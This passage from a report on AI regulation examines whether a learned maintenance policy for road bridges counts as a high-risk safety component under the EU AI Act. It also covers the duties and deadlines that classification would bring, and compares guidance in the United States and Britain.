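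The draft and the amended law may differ on that second route. For critical infrastructure, the draft limits safety components to systems that perform one of six protective functions, and it excludes tools that only optimise cost or efficiency. But the Digital Omnibus, adopted later, makes any AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. In the part of the draft on ordinary products, the European Commission gives the example of a program that makes a household gas appliance more efficient, which becomes a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. The Commission also counts wrong outputs as failures. By that reasoning, a cost-saving maintenance policy could qualify as a safety component if omitting a repair would endanger people.

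The final guidelines might settle this, but the Commission had not adopted them as of 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which reports that the consultation closed in July. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day still expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

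### What a high-risk classification would change

The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems intended for public authorities, which own most road bridges. An owner who retrains the policy every few years would have to check each time whether the new version changes the design significantly.

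The duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration at national level. Much of the evidence in a good safety case would also help to show that these duties are met. However, the Act sets no acceptable failure probability for a bridge, so an owner could meet every duty and still have to justify the 5%.

Normally, a provider can rely on *harmonised standards*, European standards that create a presumption of compliance with the parts of the law they cover. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

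Even when a critical infrastructure system counts as high-risk, the Act lets its provider assess it and declare that it complies, without an independent testing body. Authorities can ask for the documentation later. An owner who wants an independent opinion before the policy is in use has to commission one, and should write this into the contract with the vendor.

### Guidance in the United States and Britain

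Neither country has an equivalent of the EU's test for infrastructure planning tools. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations that follow it map, measure and manage the risks of an AI system and make someone responsible for them. An owner could organise a safety case around the framework, but would have to choose the limits and the tests.

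Federal agencies have stricter instructions. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires them to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Its examples of high-impact uses include the safety-critical functions of dams, so it could apply to a federal owner such as the Army Corps of Engineers if a learned policy became the main basis for repair decisions on its dams. The memorandum doesn't bind state transport departments or cities.

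In December 2025, US and Australian cyber security agencies and partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends testing AI before using it on live equipment, keeping people responsible for safety decisions, and making sure the plant can run if the AI fails. It suits the chemical dosing program in Drayton Valley better than a yearly repair plan, but a bridge owner can adopt the last recommendation directly by keeping the old planning rule and the staff who know how to use it.

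Britain relies mainly on existing safety law. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces much of it, expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In Gross's model, at least one policy has a failure probability of zero on the same budget as the trained policy, so an owner who used the trained one would have to explain why the safer one was not reasonably practicable.

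Highway authorities in England and Wales also have a legal duty to maintain their roads. If someone sues over a dangerous road, the authority can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Showing only that the policy did not select a bridge for maintenance would be a weak defence. The authority would have a much stronger case if it had a record that an engineer had seen the latest inspection, knew the policy's limits and had a reason to wait.
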